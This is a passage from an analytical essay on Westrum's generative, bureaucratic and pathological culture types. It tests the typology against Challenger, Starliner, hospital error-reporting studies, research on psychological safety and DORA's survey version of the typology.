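Vaughan reads the teleconference the same way. NASA's engineers had always demanded numerical evidence, and by that standard Thiokol's argument was weak. The cold broke no official launch rule, so Mulloy could settle the matter at his own level. Hardy testified that, as far as he knew, nobody who wanted to speak was prevented from doing so, and on Vaughan's account he could have been sincere. A warning can be rejected without anyone punishing the messenger, because the messenger and his managers already share a culture that defines what counts as a reason.

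If Vaughan is right, better information flow might not have saved Challenger. If Mulloy had told Aldrich everything at 11:30 that night, Aldrich would have heard that some engineers had worried about the cold, that the contractor had looked again, and that it now recommended launching. Thomas said he would have stopped the launch, but by then he knew what had happened. The Columbia board's comparison also supports Vaughan's interpretation, but it is not independent evidence, because she testified to the board and worked on the chapter containing it.

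### What a defender of the typology can answer

A defender of Westrum's typology can accept nearly all of this. Westrum's bureaucratic type doesn't require punishment or bad intentions, and he describes information being lost on its way up through official channels, much as Vaughan does. For the defender, Vaughan explains in detail how the bureaucratic type comes about and shows that it can cause deaths even when nobody acts in bad faith. The defender can add that the people with the strongest objections were outside the group that decided. McDonald was arguing with Mulloy at the launch site while the decision was being made in Utah, and if he had been able to telephone Aldrich routinely, Aldrich would have heard the objection in full.

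A defender of Westrum's typology would find it harder to explain why the engineers themselves had accepted damaged O-rings for years. An organization that shares information freely can share a mistaken judgment just as freely. Westrum would presumably answer that a generative organization responds to failure with inquiry, and that a real inquiry would have examined why gas was reaching the rings at all. But Thiokol and Marshall inquired repeatedly, and each inquiry ended with a reason to fly. Telling real inquiry from a gradual acceptance of the damage as normal requires knowing whether people were prepared to stop flying, which Westrum's table does not cover.

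Westrum contrasts Challenger and Columbia with Apollo 13. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon, and engineers from across NASA and its contractors worked together to bring the crew home. Among other things, they found a way to fit square air filters from one spacecraft into the round sockets of another, using what the astronauts had on board. Westrum rightly calls this an excellent example of a generative response. The comparison is weaker, though, because everyone knew within the hour that the ship was in trouble, and nobody had to persuade a doubtful manager.

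NASA had also had a warning about the tank before Apollo 13 flew. In 1965 the spacecraft's builder had raised the voltage for the tank's heaters, but the supplier kept using switches made for the lower voltage. During a test a few weeks before launch, the tank would not empty properly, so the ground crew left the heaters on for hours to boil off the oxygen. The switches failed, and the heat ruined the insulation on the wires inside. People at NASA knew that the tank had not emptied properly and decided to fly it. NASA rescued the crew well, but it had handled this faint warning about as badly as the shuttle program later handled its own.

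### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In a 2021 talk, Westrum also applied his scheme to Boeing, arguing that it built its great airliners with a generative culture, which employees compared to a family. After the merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, he says, Harry Stonecipher, who became chief executive, set out to replace it with a culture focused on making money. Two 737 MAX airliners later crashed, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS had pushed their noses down, and Boeing had not trained pilots to deal with it or described it adequately in the pilots' manual. Westrum quotes a pilot who was "left to wonder what else don't I know?"

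He calls the new culture bureaucratic but doesn't explain why. A focus on profit is different from a focus on rules and departmental territory, and by his definitions a company whose mission was to make money could pursue it in a generative way. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. Deliberate concealment is closer to the pathological type. The talk focuses on chief executives and doesn't follow any single warning through the company, so it supports the general idea of a decline much better than the label "bureaucratic".

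### Starliner, 2024

NASA's most recent inquiry of this kind concerns Starliner, a Boeing capsule that took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and NASA spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts should return in it. In September NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft the following March. NASA published the investigators' findings on February 19, 2026, and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

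The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the decision was made, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Michael Roberto, who had studied the Columbia accident with colleagues, recognized the pattern in their main passage on dissent, which he reproduces in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026). Staff thought that the leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which buys the flights, had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and the investigators concluded that this produced "organizational silence". One interviewee remembered people saying "Why bother?" Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund described in 1986.

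Two coders could easily disagree about which of Westrum's types the rest of the findings fit. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and open conflict belongs to the pathological type. Joey Roulette, reporting for Reuters, found that officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing because they feared it would quit the program, which is closer to a bureaucratic compromise between interests. Vaughan's account also fits, because thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights without a crew. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the investigations of those flights had often stopped before finding the cause and had sometimes accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly".

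How the event was classified mattered again. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's outside safety panel, argued that if managers had declared a mishap soon after the docking, everyone would have known who had the authority to decide about the crew. The managers also published no agenda for their meetings, so staff felt they had to attend every one in case the question was settled there.

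But this time the objections had an effect. Managers outside the program, including the Technical Authorities, pressed for more analysis before anyone decided, and they got it. NASA had set up the Technical Authorities after Columbia so that engineers and safety staff could reach top management without going through the program they were judging. The Space Review reported that Russ DeLoach, NASA's head of safety, said at a briefing that summer that he was focused on "combating organizational silence", even if it meant moving slowly. As the empty crew capsule came down, a thruster failed, leaving only one to control that axis. The investigators found that if that one had failed too, anyone aboard would have died.

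Westrum associates formal channels with the bureaucratic type. At NASA in 2024, however, the informal culture discouraged dissent, and a formal channel helped convey it.

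## The 2004 paper and its evidence from hospitals

Westrum wrote his 2004 paper for a medical journal, *Quality & Safety in Health Care*. He concedes at the start that in medicine the influence of culture on safety remains "a commonsense, rather than a scientific, concept". He explains how leaders produce a culture, then draws mainly on hospitals for evidence that the culture makes a difference.

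### How leaders shape what staff do with news

According to Westrum, leaders show what matters to them through rewards, punishments and symbolic gestures. Staff notice these priorities because leaders give resources to people who share them and pass over everyone else. Most long-serving employees read these signs by instinct, he writes, and the others "soon get expensive lessons". After a while, leaders don't need to order staff to hold back bad news.

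Leaders can do this without meaning to. Arthur Holland, a B-52 pilot at Fairchild Air Force Base, routinely ignored regulations and put his crew in extreme danger. His commanders admired him and punished him only mildly, so other pilots began to copy him. His influence ended when he crashed a B-52 and died. Westrum uses his case to show how a pathological culture forms. It fits the theory reasonably well even though Holland wasn't in charge, because the other pilots could see how lightly the commanders punished him.

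The leader's priorities then affect information through three variables, which Westrum calls alignment, awareness and empowerment. Alignment concerns what a person works for: the mission in a generative organization, the department in a bureaucratic one, and a boss or clique in a pathological one. Awareness is how much of the larger situation a person knows about. Empowerment is whether a person feels able to speak up and act. Westrum thinks people often stop thinking about a problem at the point where they can no longer do anything about it. For example, some radiologists recognized battered children early but often did little about it because they had little influence outside the hospital.

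Suppose a nurse notices that two very different drugs come in nearly identical bags. If she cares mainly about her own ward, she warns the next shift and leaves it there. If she doesn't know that other wards stock the same bags, it won't occur to her to warn them. And if she expects the pharmacy to ignore a nurse, she won't bother to write to it. Any one of these is enough to keep the news on her ward. (When Westrum later answered the plant manager's question about faint signals, he listed expert knowledge in place of awareness. They aren't the same thing, since this nurse could know everything about the drugs and nothing about the other wards.)

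The paper's main example of a leader improving a culture is the destroyer USS *Benfold*. Commander Michael Abrashoff had sailors learn one another's jobs and encouraged them to contribute ideas, and he changed the ship's culture within a few months. The *Benfold* became the most battle-ready ship in the Pacific Fleet and won a trophy for this in 1999. But Westrum takes the story from Abrashoff's own book, and Abrashoff may not be the best judge of how much he contributed to the ship's success.

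Westrum also points out that a ship is an isolated unit, whereas a hospital ward is part of a larger organization. He wonders whether a generative ward might become a "Cinderella" that attracts hostility from the rest of the hospital. Leadership seems to him to matter most at the two extremes, in pathological and generative cultures. The theory is therefore less good at explaining bureaucratic cultures, which he sees as compromises.

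### Six responses to a sign of trouble

Westrum calls a sign of trouble an anomaly. In the 2004 paper he illustrates six kinds of response to anomalies more than he defines them, so the descriptions below are partly based on his examples.

| Response | What people do about the sign of trouble | Example | Type that favors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Silence or punish whoever raises it | A superior threatens to fire Medicare's chief actuary over his estimates | Pathological |
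| Encapsulation | Contain the information so that it doesn't reach others at risk | The report on an airliner crash in Italy leads to no worldwide alert | Bureaucratic |
| Public relations | Reassure people and leave the problem alone | Canadians with hemophilia hear that their blood products are safe | Bureaucratic |
| Local fix | Repair this instance only | A nurse takes missing supplies from the next ward | Bureaucratic |
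| Global fix | Repair the problem wherever it may exist | Mechanics find a structural fault in one aircraft and check others of the same type | Generative |
| Inquiry | Investigate how far the problem goes and what lies behind it | A hospital rereads thousands of old biopsies after finding two errors | Generative |

Westrum is most confident about suppression, which he calls a "type marker" for pathological organizations. He says the whole set of pairings has important implications for safety "if these associations are correct", but the paper doesn't test them.

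The local fix is easy to overlook because it looks like good work. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, studied what nurses do when something goes wrong, such as a missing drug or a patient prepared for a colonoscopy she didn't need. Tucker observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals, which the researchers had chosen for their reputation for good nursing. Something went wrong about once an hour for each nurse. In 93 percent of cases the nurse found a quick way around the problem, which helped the patient, but didn't tell anyone who might be able to fix the cause. In the other 7 percent she did both. The nurses were experienced and dedicated, but they had little spare time, and hospitals admired people who coped without bothering others.

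Encapsulation can happen even when investigators publish a report. Westrum's example is the report on the ATR crash that came before Roselawn. The 2004 paper places that crash in Italy and adds that heavy pressure from the French aviation industry led the report's writers to avoid pointing fingers. Airlines elsewhere therefore got no warning that, in certain conditions, one of the aircraft's wings could suddenly dip and lose lift. (The paper says that the aircraft in Italy was an ATR-72, not a smaller ATR as in Westrum's later telling.)

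Westrum illustrates the bureaucratic responses as a group with the Canadian blood supply, which people began to suspect in the early 1980s was contaminated with HIV and hepatitis. Although Canada had had a full year to study the same problem in the United States, the authorities kept distributing potentially contaminated blood products after heat-treated ones had become available. While epidemiologists discussed the danger, people with hemophilia were being told that the products they used were safe. Drawing on the report of Horace Krever's commission of inquiry, Westrum puts the toll at more than 1,000 deaths from transfusions and an even larger number of HIV infections among people with hemophilia.

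Westrum classifies the Canadian response as encapsulation, public relations and local fixes. But he also says that the authorities "muzzled" critics, which sounds like suppression, the response he associates with the pathological type. As with the Columbia managers, the label depends on whether you go by what people did or why they did it.

His example of inquiry is Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Attleboro, Massachusetts. *Detecting and reporting medical errors* (Pietro, Shyavitz and colleagues, 2000), an account by the hospital's own managers, says that in February 1999 a urologist asked for a second look at a patient's 1996 prostate biopsy, a tissue sample that a pathologist examines for cancer. The original reading was wrong. When a second error from the same period turned up, the doctors went to the medical director, who worried about colleagues' reputations and hostile coverage. He and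 the hospital's president decided to investigate anyway, and the chief of pathology reread all 279 prostate biopsies from 1995 to 1997. He found 20 errors, including the first two.

The hospital reported itself to the state authorities, although its lawyers said it didn't have to, and arranged to check about 6,000 other biopsies. Professional bodies gave little help and asked why it wanted to expose more errors. The two outside pathologists who agreed to do the work insisted on anonymity. The hospital mailed patients 88,000 letters explaining the situation, and its managers saw no measurable harm to its workload or finances.

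Westrum writes that the regulators responded very positively, but Pietro and colleagues recall that officials arrived with statements that were "clearly critical and potentially punitive". The officials spent more than four days going through the hospital's records before concluding that the laboratory had no deficiencies. That scrutiny would matter to another hospital deciding whether to disclose an error. Pietro and colleagues don't explain why the pathologists had misread the biopsies. Since the hospital mostly looked for the same error elsewhere, its response was at least as much a global fix as an inquiry.

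### The nursing units with the most errors

Westrum's main systematic evidence is a study by Edmondson, which he calls "a most striking confirmation" of the typology. In the early 1990s she joined a team of Harvard researchers counting medication errors in hospitals. She expected to find fewer errors in units with better leadership and teamwork.

Edmondson's paper opens with a heart-surgery patient who was being given lidocaine instead of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. At least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient before an evening nurse noticed the mistake, more than 24 hours after the patient had arrived. Edmondson wanted to know whether some groups are better than others at catching such mistakes.

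According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the 1996 paper, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals for six months. They read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days (a patient day is one patient in the unit for one day). Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their units, and 159 of 289 people replied.

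The units with the best-rated nurse managers had the most errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of how well managers coached their staff was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the units in exactly the same order. Edmondson checked whether the better units had sicker patients, but adjusting for how sick the patients were made the pattern slightly stronger.

She then wondered whether the better units were just more open about errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, spent time in each unit. He ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* quotes nurses from the two units with the most errors, who told him that mistakes were "natural and normal to document". In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who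 had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

How the investigators learned of each error provides better evidence. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only because someone had volunteered the information. For errors that also appeared in the charts, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only eight units. If nurses under good managers really made more errors, the charts should have shown it too. But Psych Safety also notes a result that fits less well. Answers to a survey question about whether people in the unit held mistakes against you were only weakly related to the error rate.

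The number of known errors is the number people make multiplied by the share they reveal or somebody finds. If an open unit makes 25 errors and 23 come to light, while a frightened unit makes 50 and only two do, the frightened unit looks more than ten times safer although it makes twice as many errors. The same two counts could also come from an open unit that makes more errors. Edmondson acknowledges that her data can't distinguish these possibilities, and that in most workplaces nobody could.

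Westrum similarly thinks that staff probably fix many errors without reporting them, and that the share they report depends on the unit's culture. He therefore calls the tenfold difference "suggestive, not definitive". That seems right, but it weakens the claim of "striking confirmation". The study supports the part of his theory that says a manager's behavior affects the flow of information. It doesn't show that patients in the open units were safer, though problems are easier to work on when people can see them.

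Edmondson also disagrees with Westrum about what she found. She told Harvard Magazine, in *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), that the effect belonged to small work groups of perhaps four to 20 people and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers, not on organizational culture. She later developed the idea as psychological safety. Westrum can partly accommodate her view, because he often writes about the culture of a medical unit. But if two units in one hospital can differ this much, calling the whole hospital generative or bureaucratic may not mean much.

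### Why error reports are a poor measure of safety

Staff may report only a tiny fraction of their errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* describes how a team at a state psychiatric hospital reviewed the records of 31 patients and checked how the pharmacy dispensed drugs. The team found 2,194 medication errors. Staff had reported nine for the same patients, or about one in 240. If the hospital then halved its errors while staff became willing to report one in 60, the official count would double, and a manager who trusted it would conclude that errors were increasing.

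Researchers have also read a fall in reports as good news. A 2007 study found fewer reported medication errors in hospital nursing units that collected, analyzed and shared safety information, especially where staff trusted their manager, and it credited these practices with the improvement. Edmondson had found more reported errors in better-led units and took this as a sign of openness. Both studies may be right about the units they looked at. But if a rise and a fall can each count as evidence of a good culture, we can't tell from the number of reports whether the culture is making patients safer.

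Using reports to judge managers is even worse because, as Westrum describes, staff learn what leaders want by seeing what they reward. If a hospital praises the ward with the fewest reports, nurses will soon work out that it wants fewer reports.

Errors are easier to measure in some kinds of medical work. Sturdy could estimate an actual error rate, about 7 percent, because it had kept the tissue and another pathologist could reexamine it. At Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, the radiology chief Kim Adcock used years of patient records to measure how often each doctor missed tumors on mammograms, and he let the doctors review the images they had misread. Once a nurse has given a drug, there is much less to check, so researchers who study medication errors depend more on what people write down or admit.

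### What happened to patients

Death counts avoid this problem, because a hospital records deaths whether or not anyone feels safe speaking up. A 1986 study of intensive-care units by William Knaus and colleagues suggested that fewer patients died where staff cooperated well, but a follow-up study failed to support this. Westrum acknowledges the difficulty: "If culture makes a difference, it should not be so hard to detect." Whether a very sick patient survives may depend mostly on the illness, so a real effect of culture might be too small to detect. If so, culture matters less to survival than the accident stories suggest.

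Westrum found stronger support in a study of heart surgery by Edmondson and two colleagues, who followed teams learning a minimally invasive technique, in which surgeons operate through small openings. The teams that made the technique a regular part of their hospital's work had leaders who chose members carefully, briefed the team before operations, encouraged open discussion and played down differences in rank. Westrum takes this as strong support for the generative model over the bureaucratic one. It is good evidence that information flow helps a team learn a difficult technique. But success meant that the hospital adopted the technique, which doesn't tell us whether patients did better than they would have with ordinary surgery.

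Later researchers tested culture on a larger scale, usually with their own questionnaires rather than Westrum's types. In the winter of 2005 to 2006, 1,406 intensive-care staff at 40 American hospitals answered questions about their hospital's culture and attitudes to safety. Attitudes to safety were better where people described a culture of teamwork (the correlations were mostly around 0.5) and worse where they described hierarchy and a chain of command. This is roughly what Westrum would predict. But the same people answered both sets of questions at the same time, so those who liked their jobs may have rated everything higher, and the comparison did not include patient outcomes.

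That survey also gives some evidence against Edmondson's view that these cultures are local. Differences between intensive-care units in the same hospital accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation. But most of the hospitals had only one or two units in the survey, and two intensive-care units probably have more in common than a surgical ward and a medical one.

Hospitals tried to change their cultures before better evidence was available. Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2011), in *The effectiveness of strategies to change organisational culture to improve healthcare performance*, noted a growing emphasis on changing culture, although policymakers often left unclear what culture was supposed to do. Clay-Williams, Nosrati and colleagues (2014), in *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes*, still called the evidence for the effectiveness of system-wide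 safety programs sparse.

Research on nursing homes is somewhat more encouraging. *An integrative review of research evaluating organisational culture in residential aged care* lists six surveys that found some positive associations between aspects of culture and the quality of care, measured by government ratings, researchers' observations or staff reports. A survey that measures many aspects of culture is likely to find a few associations by chance. The review also covers two quantitative studies of psychotropic drugs, which affect mood and behavior and can be used to keep residents quiet. Both found that homes with a culture centered on their residents used fewer of these drugs. Researchers can count prescriptions without asking anyone to admit a mistake. However, a home with more staff might find it easier both to focus on its residents and to do without the drugs.

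## Psychological safety and how far it overlaps with generative culture

After the hospital study, Edmondson looked for the same differences in openness at an ordinary company. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines team psychological safety as a shared belief among a team's members that they can take interpersonal risks with one another. An interpersonal risk is anything that might make you look incompetent or troublesome to colleagues, such as admitting an error, asking for help or disagreeing. Members mostly take this belief for granted.

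She distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, since members of a close-knit team may avoid disagreeing with one another. People on a safe team can still have high standards. They expect that colleagues won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up.

### The furniture company

Edmondson studied an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, which she calls Office Design Incorporated. Its teams included salespeople, managers, product developers and crews that built chairs. She sat in on meetings, interviewed members and wrote a survey in language they would recognize, which 427 people from 51 teams answered. For each team, two or three managers who received its work filled in a separate survey about its performance.

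Members rated seven statements from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One was "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you," and another was "It is safe to take a risk on this team." The rest covered raising tough problems, asking for help, being rejected for being different, being undermined and having one's skills valued. Other statements measured learning behavior, meaning how much the team sought outside information, questioned assumptions and reviewed its own way of working.

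Teams that felt safer reported more learning behavior, with a correlation of 0.80. As in the survey of intensive-care staff, the same people answered both sets of questions. But here the outside managers also saw more learning in the safer teams (0.60), and they gave better performance ratings to teams that reported more learning behavior (0.52).

Edmondson's theory is that psychological safety improves performance indirectly, by letting people ask questions, admit mistakes and experiment, which she calls learning behavior. She tested for this effect, called mediation, by checking whether safety still predicted performance after she controlled for learning behavior. On its own, an extra point of safety was associated with about 0.67 points more on the managers' seven-point performance rating. Among teams with equal learning behavior, the difference shrank to 0.25 points, which could easily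 be chance, while learning behavior still predicted performance.

This fits her theory, but she surveyed everyone at about the same time, so she couldn't rule out that doing well makes a team feel safe. Safety and learning behavior were also so closely correlated that few teams can have been high in one and low in the other, which makes it hard to separate their effects with only 51 teams.

The interviews make the mechanism easier to believe. On the Stain Team, which finished furniture parts, a member named Margie recalled that when the next crew complained about drips, people used to look for something that crew had done wrong. Now they thanked the crew and removed the drips. When team members were unsure about a part, they asked outsiders to look at it without saying what worried them, so that the answer would be honest. They did this even though the company often pulled members away and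 left two or three people to do the work of six.

A long-time member of the Publications Team, which made brochures for dealers, said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well." Members kept to their own assignments, and someone complained that people were leaving but the problems remained. Two other teams in the company did the same job, and the three scored 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9 for psychological safety. A company-wide average would have hidden the difference. Across all the teams, roughly 39 percent of the variation in people's answers on psychological safety was between teams, which supports Edmondson's view that it is local to the team.

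### Later evidence

Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. The table gives some of the correlations they found with psychological safety, which they adjusted upward to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
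| Learning behavior | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Psychological safety has fairly strong links with information sharing and learning, but its link with performance is less certain. For individuals, the correlation with performance was 0.40 when somebody judged the performance and 0.07 when researchers had an objective measure. It was also 0.54 in published studies and only 0.19 in unpublished ones, so journals may have favored stronger results. For groups, the subject of Edmondson's theory, Frazier and colleagues found no significant difference by type of measure or publication status, so the smaller correlation of 0.29 may be more trustworthy. For individuals, the correlation with voice, which means suggesting improvements at work, was only 0.31, so feeling safe evidently isn't the only thing that affects whether people speak up.

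Many managers know psychological safety through Google's Project Aristotle, a study of 115 engineering teams and 65 sales teams described in the company's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015). The researchers considered measuring engineers by the bugs they fixed, but Google's leaders objected that more fixes mean somebody made more bugs. Edmondson had a similar difficulty with nurses' error reports. The researchers settled on ratings by executives, team leaders and team members, plus sales against quota. They then ran more than 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables and named five things that mattered, with psychological safety first. The others were dependability, clear structure, meaning and impact.

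Google states that executives rated people on teams with stronger cultures as effective twice as often. But its account gives no effect sizes, margins of error or data, so an outsider can't tell how far psychological safety ranked ahead of the other factors or whether the ranking would hold in a second study. Part of the result may be circular, because team members told the researchers that culture was the most important sign of an effective team, and their ratings were one of the four measures of effectiveness. The executives' ratings and the sales figures are better evidence, because executives cared mainly about results.

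A more recent review, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, examines only the questionnaires. It covers 217 studies from a literature search in October 2021. All of them relied on self-reports, and none observed behavior. To learn whether people on safe teams report more faults, a researcher therefore needs studies that also collected other data, as Edmondson's hospital study did.

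Speaking up can also take more time than it is worth. Edmondson pointed out in 1999 that asking questions and experimenting take time, and that a team with very repetitive work and little to improve, such as one on a machine-paced assembly line, might perform worse for doing them. She offered this as a caution and hadn't tested it. The idea is plausible for everyday output, but it would worry an accident investigator. The Perkin-Elmer technicians who measured the position of Hubble's lens were following a procedure, and one question about the spacers might have saved the mirror. A manager who rated them on ordinary days would have seen little benefit in their asking questions.

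### Where the ideas differ

Westrum and Edmondson both expect people to hold back bad news when they fear the reaction, and both think leaders set the tone, but they are describing different things.

| | Psychological safety | Generative culture |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it | A team | An organization, or sometimes a unit within it |
| What it consists of | A belief about how colleagues will react | A pattern in how people handle information |
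| Where the news goes | To teammates and the team's leader | To whoever needs it, across departments if necessary |
| What happens next | Nobody punishes the speaker | Somebody investigates and acts |

The last row is probably the most important, because none of Edmondson's seven statements is about whether anyone acts on a problem once a member has raised it. Acting is part of Westrum's definition of the generative type, in which failure leads to inquiry and people implement new ideas. A manager who listens warmly to every warning and then does nothing could have a psychologically safe team, but Westrum would say he neglects messengers.

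Edmondson proposed that team members admit errors more readily if, besides feeling safe, they believe the team can do something useful with the information. She called this belief team efficacy, and it is close to Westrum's empowerment. Once she accounted for safety, team efficacy predicted outside managers' ratings of the team's learning but not the members' own ratings. However, her questions covered only the team's own ability, not whether another department would listen.

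Edmondson and Westrum also separate cause from effect differently. Edmondson treats seeking information outside the team as learning behavior, a result of psychological safety that she measures separately, while Westrum treats it as part of the culture itself. His generative type therefore looks broader than psychological safety alone, but much of the difference disappears when you compare it with her whole model. The main remaining difference is that his type includes how the rest of the organization responds.

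### A safe team whose warnings go nowhere

Suppose a crew like the Stain Team starts using a new varnish, and some finished desktops turn yellow near a window. One member says at once that she may have mixed it wrongly, and nobody blames her. The crew mixes a fresh batch, asks outsiders for a blind opinion and finds that sunlight is ruining the varnish. Everyone on the crew would respond favorably to all seven of Edmondson's statements.

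The supervisor sends a complaint to the purchasing department, which deals with goods that fail their specification. The varnish meets its specification, because nobody thought to include sunlight in it, so a clerk files the complaint away. The sales department would care a great deal, but the form doesn't list it. A few months later, customers begin returning desks.

In Westrum's terms this company is bureaucratic, because it neglects messengers and tolerates bridging. More training in psychological safety would not help. The company needs somebody to ask who else should know about the varnish, or a crew that feels free to phone the sales department. If it surveys only its teams' psychological safety, it will get a good score and won't detect the problem.

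The Hubble case was similar in that the worried staff did get their concerns to the division manager. Over time, the crew may also stop sending complaints because it sees no point in them, like the Starliner staff who said "Why bother?", though its members remain as kind to each other as ever.

### Good channels and frightened teams

Suppose the staff of a company's incident desk read every report within a day, send it to each department it might concern and publish what they did about it. In one workshop, however, the foreman ridicules anyone who makes a mistake. A worker there drops a metal casting, sees no crack and puts it back on the shelf. On a team where mistakes weren't ridiculed, he would have mentioned it to the woman next to him, who knows that this alloy can crack on the inside. Instead he says nothing, so he never learns that the drop was worth reporting.

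The incident desk receives no reports from this workshop. If the managers reason as Pringle did about meteors, they will conclude that it is their safest workshop.

Anonymous reports would help only a little. Only one person dropped the casting, so the report would identify him. A form also can't replace the conversation in which a vague worry becomes definite. Von Braun's engineer would have had both problems, because he was the one who had touched the circuit and his own check had found nothing wrong.

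Someone who spent a week in the workshop would call this company pathological, even though its written procedures look generative. The row on messengers in Westrum's table can reveal this, but only if the person filling it in asks the workers. The remedy is to replace the foreman or change how the foreman behaves, and better reporting channels won't help until that happens.

These cases show that psychological safety is not sufficient for good information flow. It is not strictly necessary either, because people sometimes speak without feeling safe, as Colonel Broughton did about the ejection seats, and a separate channel can carry some dissent around a hostile group, as the Technical Authorities did at NASA in 2024. Still, a company that relies on unusual courage will miss most of what its staff know.

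### Are they statistically distinct?

DORA has treated psychological safety and generative culture as separate. In a diagram of its research model, DORA (2020) listed "Westrum Organizational Culture" and "Culture of Psychological Safety" next to each other and to "Climate for Learning". In its 2019 research, DORA reported that a culture of psychological safety predicted software delivery performance, organizational performance and productivity. It also reports that generative culture predicts software delivery performance and organizational performance.

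To show that two constructs are different, and not just listed separately, researchers would have to ask the same people both sets of questions, then check whether the answers form one cluster or two and whether each set predicts something the other misses. Edmondson ran the first check on psychological safety and learning behavior, and the two separated cleanly despite their high correlation. But she wrote that her data could not conclusively distinguish psychological safety from related ideas, especially trust.

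Frazier and colleagues found that psychological safety helped predict performance beyond what trust in a leader, support from peers or engagement with one's work could explain, but they didn't include Westrum's types. None of these researchers reports a test of psychological safety against generative culture, and DORA's summary and diagram don't contain one either, so whether the two are statistically distinct remains open.

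The best available hint of the overlap is in Edmondson's own data. One of her scales, context support, covered whether the team got the information it needed, could find expert help and was "kept in the dark" about plans. It therefore roughly measured information flow as seen from inside a team. Its correlation with psychological safety was 0.70, and the true figure may be higher because the scale was not very reliable.

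A survey of team members alone could make psychological safety and generative culture look more alike than they are. Members of the Publications Team rated their context support at 3.3, well below the 4.5 and 5.4 of the other two publications teams, but outside managers rated all three about the same. The managers may have missed something, or people who feel unsafe may also come to feel uninformed.

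The wording of later questionnaires adds to the overlap. Five of DORA's six statements about Westrum's generative culture concern "my team", although DORA lists focusing only on local team cultures as a common pitfall. The other, that people don't punish messengers for bad news, would fit easily into Edmondson's scale. Conversely, Sexton's *Psychological Safety Culture Survey* (2025) describes a hospital scale for psychological safety that includes an item on whether management would act on a suggestion about quality, which is closer to Westrum's subject.

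That hospital scale has six statements, and people answer them consistently enough to justify a single score. In the average hospital or other facility, 77 percent of staff agreed that it was easy to ask questions, but only 63 percent expected management to act on their suggestions. The two statements are worded differently, so the gap may not mean much by itself. But a unit like the varnish crew, whose members can say anything to each other but expect management to do nothing, would score fairly well on five statements and badly on the sixth, and anyone who looked only at the total could easily miss the problem.

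## DORA's survey version of the typology and what it predicts

In many companies, developers write software and a separate operations team keeps it running. Forsgren, Humble and Kim write in *Accelerate* (2018) that when a company rewards developers for speed and operations staff for stability, the developers hand over poor code and the operations staff protect themselves with slow approval procedures. DevOps is a movement to get the two groups working together, which Westrum would call bridging. People in the movement assumed that culture mattered, but culture is hard to measure.

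The researcher Nicole Forsgren took up that problem with the writers Jez Humble and Gene Kim in late 2013. They joined a yearly survey that the software company Puppet had started, and their research program became DORA. According to IT Revolution's *Westrum’s Organizational Model in Technology Organizations* (2021), a post adapted from their book, they wanted a definition of culture that they could measure and that would predict results. They chose to focus on shared values, which people can discuss, rather than on unspoken assumptions, which are hard to put into words, or visible things such as mission statements. They used Westrum's types for this purpose.

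The types came from the study of accidents, so the three had to argue that the types would also apply to business. They reasoned that safety is a kind of performance in a hospital, so a culture that predicts safety might also predict how well people deliver software. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but software failures are quite different from accidents. Software fails often, somebody usually notices, and a team can often repair it within hours. When a space shuttle has a damaged wing, its managers have one chance to listen to a warning. A team that handles ordinary failures well may or may not listen to a warning about a rare disaster.

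### The six statements

In their conference talk *What We Learned from the 2016 State of DevOps Report*, Forsgren and Humble (2016) describe how they turned Westrum's table into survey questions. They used only the generative column and rewrote it as strong statements, since people can't strongly disagree with a vague one. Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neither agree nor disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). According to Forsgren, Westrum wrote to ask what she had done with his work, and told her she had applied it "quite intelligently".

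The table compares the current statements in DORA's guide with the wording in Forsgren's slides from about 2016, *What We Learned from Four Years of Sciencing the Crap Out of DevOps*. The last column shows an imaginary respondent's answers.

| Current statement | Wording in about 2016 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Information is actively sought | Same | 5 |
| Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news | Failures are learning opportunities, and messengers of them are not punished | 2 |
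| Responsibilities are shared | Same | 6 |
| Cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded | Same | 5 |
| Failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system | Failure causes inquiry | 3 |
| New ideas are welcomed | Same | 6 |

In the older version the statement about messengers began with "On my team", as the other five still do.

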